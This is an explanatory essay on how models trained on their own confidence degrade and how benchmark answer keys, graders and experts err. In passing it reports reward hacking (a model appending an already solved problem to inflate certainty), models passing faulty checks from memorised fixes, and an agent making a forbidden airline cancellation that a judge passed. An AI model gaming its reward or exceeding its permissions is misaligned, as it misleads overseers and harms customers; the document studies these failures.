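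*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also objects that majority voting discards all information about the minority answers, which may include the right one on hard problems. Later that year, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* notes that the field still lacks a formal account of when a model's votes are reliable enough to train on.

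### Why the gains fade

Performance under internal rewards first rose and then fell with every signal that He and colleagues used. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern with three signals on most of their models. Performance usually peaked before 20 steps, and some models ended up worse than they began. They attribute the decline partly to the loss of words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark the point where a model reconsiders. These words tend to appear where the model is uncertain, so training that rewards certainty makes them rarer. In one Qwen model their frequency fell from 5.4% to 3.4% over 80 steps, and the model became quicker to settle on its first idea, including when that idea was wrong.

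Jin and colleagues found a more drastic version of this in programming. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already wrote long chains of reasoning. Trained with real test cases, it solved 15.4% of the test problems after 100 steps. With the best internal signal, it reached 16.6% after 30 steps and then declined, and with self-certainty it fell to 9.3% by step 200. Solutions shrank from about 7,300 tokens to 1,050 or fewer, because short answers got higher certainty scores regardless of the problem's difficulty.

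A model can also learn to raise its score without solving anything. Zhao and colleagues scored solutions with a fixed copy of the original model. After about 100 steps, the model in training had learned to append a second, already solved problem to each answer. Its certainty rose and its accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when they let the scoring model change along with the one in training. With an entropy reward, though, their smallest model ended up producing the same character whatever the question.

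Researchers disagree somewhat about whether better settings can prevent the decline. He and colleagues conclude that its timing depends on the model's initial knowledge, not on engineering choices. Jin and colleagues found that the number of samples and the randomness of sampling affected how soon it came, but changing the settings only delayed the collapse. Zhao and colleagues, however, avoided one collapse by cutting the learning rate to a third.

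Rewarding a model for its own confidence works better under some conditions than others. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the Qwen model that had trained heavily on mathematics kept improving throughout, while models already fine-tuned to follow instructions gained little or got worse. Prabhudesai and colleagues got gains from fine-tuned models, but they mostly trained on the same small sets of questions they tested on. Small sets are safer, according to He and colleagues, who find that training on them avoids collapse even when all the model's initial preferences are wrong.

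Without an answer key, it is hard to know when to stop training. The model's confidence keeps rising while its accuracy falls, so a developer who watched only confidence would have no independent check and could mistake the decline for improvement. A sudden drop in the length of solutions is a useful warning that needs no answer key, but it doesn't identify the training step at which the model was most accurate.

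Briefly training a model on its own confidence may still be useful before training it with real answers. Zhao and colleagues trained a model for one pass through the MATH problems on self-certainty, then one pass with the answer key. It scored 67.2%, compared with 64.4% after two passes with the answer key. Jin and colleagues found no such benefit for programming, and starting from a model that had already collapsed made the later training worse.

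### New reliability, or better use of earlier training?

If a model's score on new MATH problems rises from 54% to 61%, it has become more reliable on those problems, whatever caused the rise. It is harder to tell whether the training taught it to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

Most of the evidence suggests that rewarding a model for its own confidence doesn't make it reason better. Much of the early gain comes from formatting. The benefit is small on questions that depend on knowledge the model may lack, as in GPQA, and largest on subjects its earlier training had already covered. He and colleagues conclude that internal rewards amplify a model's existing preferences and don't help it discover new knowledge. This fits the theory in the previous section that the supervision in these methods comes from the pretrained model.

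The strongest evidence on the other side is Zhao and colleagues' coding result and Zuo and colleagues' finding that a trained model can beat the original model's vote. In both cases the model solved problems it had usually got wrong. But a model can do that by more consistently combining skills it already has, for instance by planning a program before writing it. Neither result required a fact or technique missing from its earlier training.

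Training with an answer key may not add much new ability either. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yang Yue and co-authors, which found that such training made a model more likely to succeed on a single attempt but no more likely to succeed at least once in many attempts. If that is right, both kinds of training mainly change how often a model gives answers it could already produce. Training with a key can still favour a right answer that the model seldom gives, as it did with the three solutions that reached 5 pencils, but it could not have done so if none of the ten solutions had reached 5.

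## How far can the outside standards themselves be trusted?

An answer key can stop a model from reinforcing its own common mistakes during training, but only where the key is right. Keys for school arithmetic are nearly always right, but keys for the harder tests that developers use to compare their best models contain many more errors.

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked for Epoch AI, a research institute. Epoch AI once estimated, from a second review of a random sample, that about 1 in 20 problems contained an error. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* put the share with errors at 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12. If all those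 errors had changed the expected answer, a flawless solver would have scored only 58% on the old version.

The first estimate was probably so low because checking a problem means redoing hours of specialist work, and a reviewer who has seen the author's solution can make the same mistake. The two counts may also be based on different definitions of an error. Epoch didn't specify in its notices which models helped or how, so it isn't clear whether the models' own answers to the problems exposed the errors.

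### Programs as answer keys

SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, uses a set of small programs as its answer key. A model reads a description of a fault in a real piece of software and writes a repair. The testers then run the programs to see how the repaired software behaves.

OpenAI had already cleaned up this collection in 2024, when it had three experts independently review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found that 59.4% of these problems had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible for any model or person to solve.

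In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the checks required details that the description didn't specify. One check required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a working repair that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the checks covered features that the description didn't mention. For example, a programmer had repaired three faults at once, but the description covered only one. The 138 problems were the hardest for o3, so their 59.4% error rate doesn't apply to the whole collection. But even if the other 362 were all sound, about 16% of the 500 would be faulty.

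A model can pass a faulty check if it remembers the original repair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only" that the problem description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it knew about the parameter from the software's release notes. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of the original repairs or descriptions for some problems. High scores therefore came partly from earlier exposure to the answers.

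OpenAI recommended a newer collection, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes its audit of the 731 public problems. An automated filter flagged 286 problems based on the instructions, the models' attempts and the checks. Investigator agents (models that can run programs and inspect files) then examined each flagged problem several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken problems, or 27.4% of the total. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged problem and together marked 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's final estimate was that about 30% of the problems are broken.

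The engineers and the agents differed most over checks loose enough to accept incomplete repairs. This was the engineers' most common choice of fault for 9.4% of the problems in the collection, and the agents' for 4.1%. Loose checks help explain how the best model passed 80.3% of the problems when about 30% were broken. Even if it solved every sound problem, it must also have passed about a third of the broken ones.

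### Errors that nobody looks for

Reviewing only the items that strong models get wrong makes it easier to find mistakes in an answer key. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on an Arabic language model, covers 69,168 test items. Its developers collected every item that at least one of several strong models got wrong, and had three models from different companies review the question, the options and the listed answer. They removed 5.3% of the items overall, but 18.2% of one medical test. This process skipped items on which all the strong models matched the key, so an item stayed in if its listed answer was a popular misconception that the models shared.

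*MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected version of a test on long documents, has the same limitation. Its corrections come from questions that one system answered confidently but scored zero on. It acknowledges that the overall error rate is still unknown and that only an audit of randomly chosen questions would establish it. It also lists about 95 questions on which a capable system disagreed with the answer key, but which the reviewers left unchanged because they couldn't prove the key wrong.

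An audit of medical questions in *From Small to Large* (2026) includes a partial remedy. The language model Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 612 answers from the answer key: 445 on which the four best models disagreed, 107 that all twelve models in the study got wrong, and 60 drawn at random from those that all twelve got right. It didn't know which group a question came from, and it chose its own answer before rating the key. A second reviewer then tried to defend the key against each complaint. Of 136 complaints, 125 survived. At least 59 of these were about questions that every model missed, and 60 were about questions on which the best models disagreed, so at most 6 were about the 60 questions that every model got right.

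Removing the 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two or three percentage points and barely changed the models' ranking. A school that only wants to pick the best of several models can therefore tolerate more mistakes in the answer key than one that wants to know how often the best model is right. But the reviewers were trained systems, and clinicians have not yet checked their decisions. In 45 cases the second reviewer chose the same answer as the models it was assessing, which could mean that the key is wrong or that the reviewer and the models share a mistake.

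Experts may be unable to settle the answers to some questions. *HLE-Verified* (2026) sorts the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many subjects, into 668 that passed review, 1,143 that reviewers revised, and 689 that remain uncertain. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average after the revision, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong.

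### When graders disagree

The person or program that compares an answer with the key can also make mistakes. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) sorts apparent mistakes into model errors, benchmark errors (a faulty question or reference solution) and grader errors. Typically, a grader error occurs when a program that compares formulas by rule rejects a correct one because it is in an unfamiliar form. For example, a crude program might treat sin x cos x and ½ sin 2x as different answers, although they are equal.

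Graders disagree much more when the task is an action in the world. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) recorded 2,160 episodes in which a model acted as a customer service agent for an airline or a shop and could change the company's database. The benchmark scores each episode by comparing the final database with the correct one. Companies that deploy such agents have no correct database, so they often have a language model read the conversation and decide whether the agent did well.

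The judging model gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged an episode twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on 56.2% of episodes. Random pass-or-fail verdicts would agree on about 50%. In one episode, a customer asked to cancel a booking that the airline's rules didn't allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway and ended the conversation politely, and the judge passed the episode.

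To find out which grader was right, Im had two people label 120 episodes. They confirmed 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change. The judge passed at least 10 of these, with or without the company's rules. A stronger judge passed 6 without the rules. With them it caught all 11, but it also failed most of the correct episodes. A simple program did better, catching all 11 by checking only whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent had made one.

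That comparison is a little unfair to the judge, because the program relied on the benchmark's answer key, which showed that no change was due. A company handling new customer requests has no such key. Eleven episodes are also too few to rank the judges precisely. The benchmark's scoring misses some violations too. Im cites a study of the same airline tasks by Ella Rabinovich and co-authors, in which 8% to 17% of the changes broke the rules even though the final database matched the key.

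Experts disagree even when they follow the same written instructions. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, had experts assess AI-written news answers. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. It was between 0.69 and 0.83 for the quality of sources and 0.72 for neutrality. When experts disagreed, a senior expert decided. If the disagreement seemed to reflect reasonable differences of opinion, a larger group discussed it, and a majority vote settled what the group could not. (The company Forum AI, which builds such evaluations, published this assessment of its own method.)

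The automated judge matched the experts' consensus well, but that consensus partly reflects who sat on the panel. If three of five experts call an answer neutral, the answer key lists it as neutral, and a model that gives the other two experts' answer is marked wrong. One can at least check whether a source later proved accurate, but no later event shows whether a report was neutral.

### Proofs, programs, instruments and opinions

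A proof checker is the strictest outside standard available. Lean is a programming language in which people can write mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a program to check every step. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, unless Lean itself has a fault. The result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the argument, and the check can be repeated.

The checker doesn't test whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Someone who misreads the problem about Arnel's pencils might formalise it as 5 × 8 ÷ 10 = 4 and give a valid proof. Definitions can cause subtler failures. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 comes out as 0, and Lean accepts a proof that a − b is never below zero. A theorem can also be true because nothing satisfies its conditions. For example, one can prove that every even prime greater than 2 is divisible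 by 7, since no such primes exist.

Only some of the mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 have formal proofs. Without one, a mathematician has to check that every step follows. If there is a formal proof, she can skip the steps, but she must still read the formal theorem and every definition it uses, and decide whether they match the claim in ordinary words. This is usually much less work, but a program can't do it by checking the proof again.

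According to *About FrontierMath*, each problem in Epoch AI's collection of unsolved problems asks for a mathematical object or algorithm that is hard to find but that a custom program can check, such as whole numbers that solve an equation. Epoch avoided Lean partly because some problems are hard to formalise, and partly because a solver would need skill at writing formal proofs as well as at mathematics. It also worried that an AI system might exploit obscure bugs in Lean.

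Epoch's programs can confirm that an object has the required properties, but they can't confirm that no such object exists, and Epoch guesses that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution. Some programs accept strong numerical evidence instead of a proof. Epoch tests the programs on similar problems with known solutions, and it counts a problem as solved only after a mathematician has confirmed the result.

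Running a program is a good check on what it does, but the faulty SWE-bench problems show that someone still has to work out what it should do. Measurements can be checked against physical objects. If a kitchen scale reads 1,020 grams for a 1,000-gram standard weight, its owner can detect and correct the error without knowing the weight of anything else she puts on the scale. But she has to trust the standard weight and assume that the error is similar for flour.

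Expert opinion can address questions that the other three standards can't, such as whether a diagnosis was sensible given what the doctor knew. Goldfarb and colleagues cite work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who found that expert intuition is trustworthy when the subject has stable patterns and the expert has had long practice with feedback. Experts do poorly in fields without these conditions, such as long-range political prediction. This suggests trusting a radiologist whose diagnoses are later checked against surgical results more than a panel whose judgments are never checked.

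### Inherited correction and live correction

Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, distinguishes two ways facts can constrain a model's output. The first, *derivative answerability*, comes from past corrections that shaped the training text. For example, when chemists find and fix a wrongly recorded melting point, later books contain the better figure, and a model trained on those books tends to output it. The second, *live answerability*, requires a way for a new discrepancy to affect the answer, such as a thermometer reading or a search of current records.

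Reynolds gives the example of a claim that a sample contains 3.2 mg of lead. If the claim is wrong, a laboratory that weighs the sample with a calibrated instrument, keeps logs and reports mistakes can be corrected. A model that produces the same sentence because such numbers are common in similar reports can't be corrected, although the sentence is equally true or false in both cases. Reynolds accepts that a model's words may refer to lead, but he denies that reference brings any ability to detect or repair an error about it.

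He assesses the whole arrangement of model, tools, records and reviewers. It has *corrective control* over some subject if, to a sufficient degree:

- changes in the facts can reach it
- it can register a discrepancy against a standard it can consult
- the checking signal doesn't merely repeat the original error
- the discrepancy is specific enough to guide a response
- the arrangement can change its answer for the better in time

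A thermometer whose separate monitor correctly reports drift fails the last condition if everyone ignores the alerts. If a marking model misreads Arnel's problem and passes the wrong sum to a calculator, the check fails the third condition because the calculator's answer is based on the same misreading.

An answer key corrects a model only during training, and afterwards the model keeps only the effects of those corrections. Reynolds points out that a model that learned arithmetic this way can't tell whether a figure it has just produced is right. Answer keys also keep only the effects of past corrections. FrontierMath's corrected key contains the results of the 2026 review, but any error the review missed will remain until someone compares the key with something else.

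From this Reynolds derives predictions about which additions should help with which tasks:

| Addition | Should help with | Should help little with |
|---|---|---|
| Searching current records | Recent facts, exact quotations and sources | Questions that need a new measurement or experiment |
| Taking the most common of several answers | Consistency | Facts that the model has wrong |
| Ratings by people | Conversational manner | Truth, unless the raters have evidence |
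| Images | Recognising objects | Precise measurement |
| Running code and revising it | Errors that the run exposes | Mistakes about what the program is for |

One proposed experiment would give a medical model a search tool, a measuring tool or both. The model's answers to questions covered by a published guideline should improve mainly with the search tool, and its answers about a particular patient's present condition mainly with the measuring tool. Equal gains from the search tool on both kinds of question would count against the theory. Another experiment would compare two checkers with equal accuracy and information. If the original model gives 100 wrong answers, a checker from the same family that repeats 60 of these mistakes can catch at most 40, while a separately trained one that repeats 10 can catch up to 90.

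Nobody has tested these predictions on real systems. Reynolds has tried his method of analysis on simulated data, which he says can't support the theory because he specified how the data were generated. He also concedes that a simpler account, in which models do better when given more relevant information, predicts much the same results in the medical experiment. The extra detail in his theory would be justified only if the theory made better predictions about new combinations of tools and tasks than the simpler account does. The theory's five conditions are still useful for deciding whether a check is worth having.

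### Learning norms from imperfect feedback

If answer keys, graders and experts all make mistakes, a developer might want a system that never treats any of them as final. Abram Demski, who researches AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), has proposed a research programme with this aim. Jérémy describes the proposal and its difficulties in a review for the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field.

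Demski takes language learning as his guiding example. Nobody can state all the rules of English, much of what people write contains mistakes, and speakers sometimes approve of bad sentences. Children still learn to tell correct usage from common mistakes, whereas a pretrained model learns to reproduce the mistakes too.

A system that learned norms in this way would treat every piece of feedback as possibly wrong and open to reinterpretation. Suppose raters approved 100 replies that recommend antibiotics for colds, and the system later learned that these raters know little medicine. Demski wants the system to revise what it had concluded from all 100 approvals, without anyone rating the replies again.

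Demski extends this to the *loss function*, the formula for how bad an output is, which training tries to minimize. If developers can't write a perfect one, they can have the system learn it from people. But then they need a formula for how well it has learned, which may also be imperfect, and so on. Demski wants learning at every level, with lessons from one level carrying over to the others, because people can't give separate feedback on infinitely many. He also wants people to be able to correct the system's reasoning as well as its conclusions, with no part of the system exempt, since a separate part that enforced the corrections could itself be faulty.

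Demski's first attempt uses *quantilizers*. A quantilizer ranks a range of options that people consider fairly safe and picks at random from the top, say, 10%. It doesn't simply take the highest scorer, because the highest score may come from an error in the scoring. In his version, further quantilizers choose the scoring formula, the safe range and the percentage, and others choose the inputs to those. He looks for a state that another round of choosing would leave unchanged. Many such states exist, some of them bad, so the result depends on where the process starts. A harmful component could also select successors that look harmless but have hidden faults, and then disappear, which would leave nothing for later feedback to remove. Demski concluded that this version doesn't allow feedback to be fully reinterpreted.

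Jérémy examines three ways to stop the regress and finds none satisfying. A system could learn how to translate feedback into what people meant, but that translation would also need feedback. It could apply one principle at every level, such as a preference for simple explanations, but something would have to show that the principle was sound. Or it could have a single level that judges itself, but its conclusions would depend heavily on its starting assumptions. Jérémy also doubts the language example, since journalism and fiction have different norms and there may be no single ideal of correct English for a system to approach.

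The audits suggest that learning doesn't require a top level that can't be wrong, so the regress need not prevent it. Fallible engineers, helped by fallible models, corrected checks that other engineers had written, and nobody first proved that any of these people or models was reliable. Adding a level helps if its errors differ from those of the level below. If the people who rate the raters also believe that antibiotics cure colds, they won't correct that error, and adding more levels with the same belief won't help. Demski's programme can therefore avoid an infinite hierarchy, but it still needs sources of feedback that go wrong in different ways.

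### How a key and a model can correct each other

How much two fallible sources can correct each other depends on how their errors are related. Suppose an answer key to 1,000 yes-or-no questions has 50 wrong answers. Model A is wrong on 10% of the questions and model B on 2%, and their errors are independent of the key's. Model C saw the key in training. It is wrong on 2% of the questions that the key gets right, and it repeats 40 of the key's 50 mistakes.

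| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90.0% | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Score against the key | 86.0% | 93.2% | 97.1% |
| Disagreements with the key | 140 | 68 | 29 |
| Disagreements where the key is wrong | 45 | 49 | 10 |

Someone who reviewed every disagreement between model A and the key would find most of the key's errors, but the key would be right in about two-thirds of those disagreements. Model B would leave half as many disagreements to review, and the key would usually be wrong in them. A more accurate independent model therefore exposes the key's errors more efficiently, but those errors also distort its score more. Model C gets the highest score, although B is more accurate, and comparing C with the key reveals little about the key's errors.

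*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) provides a real case that resembles model B. It tested 103 models on 10,980 difficult pictures, and 42% to 48% of the apparent errors of the five most accurate models were on pictures that reviewers had flagged as mislabelled. The true share may be higher, because the models used to review part of the collection missed about a third of the wrong labels that a human annotator found.

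On cybersecurity questions, the answer key did much better. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examines questions on which at least half the models chose the same answer and the key listed another. Another model then checked each case against authoritative sources. The key was right in 65.4% of cases, and only the key was wrong in 23.8%. In the rest, the verdict was uncertain or both answers were wrong. Replacing the key's answers with the majority's would have added more errors than it removed.

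Several models can agree on a wrong answer when the answer key is correct, because models often make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) covers models that interpret images. When two of these models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases, compared with 26% to 27% by chance. On 134 of 1,500 questions, every model that gave a usable answer chose the same option, but the key listed a different one. The paper treats these questions as candidates for human review, and agreement between models can't justify more than that.

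A tester can sometimes find out whether a model resembles C by correcting the answer key and marking the model again. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) does this for a task in which a model chooses the dictionary meaning of a word in a sentence. Models proposed labels to reconsider, and independent experts decided each case by a two-out-of-three rule fixed in advance. On the 211 items whose label changed, GPT-5.5 gained 190 and lost 5. Memorised labels can't explain this gain, because a model repeating the old labels would have lost marks. Some of the gain probably comes from how the items were selected, since models' objections helped to choose them.

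*Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) proposes a more direct test for speech recognition. The test finds places where the official transcript contradicts the recording and counts how often a model reproduces the transcript's mistake instead of the spoken words. A model that relied only on the audio would have little reason to make the same mistake, so a high count suggests that the model has learned patterns in the official transcripts.

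The reviewer who settles a disagreement also has to be independent, both of the model and of whoever wrote the answer key. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examines tests of applying written policies and traces errors in them to a program that generated the reference answers and made the same mistakes as the program that checked them. People can also repeat the key's mistakes if they read the official answer first. OpenAI's engineers formed a view of each SWE-bench Pro problem before they saw the automated analysis, though they had the reference solution. The medical auditor chose its own answer before rating the key, while the reviewers for *Jais 3* saw the listed answer from the start.

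A reviewer who checks only the questions on which model C and the key disagree will miss the 40 mistakes they share, even if she is a perfect reviewer. Those mistakes are among the 971 questions on which the model and the key agree. If she drew 100 of these questions at random and worked them out herself, she could expect to find about four of the mistakes.
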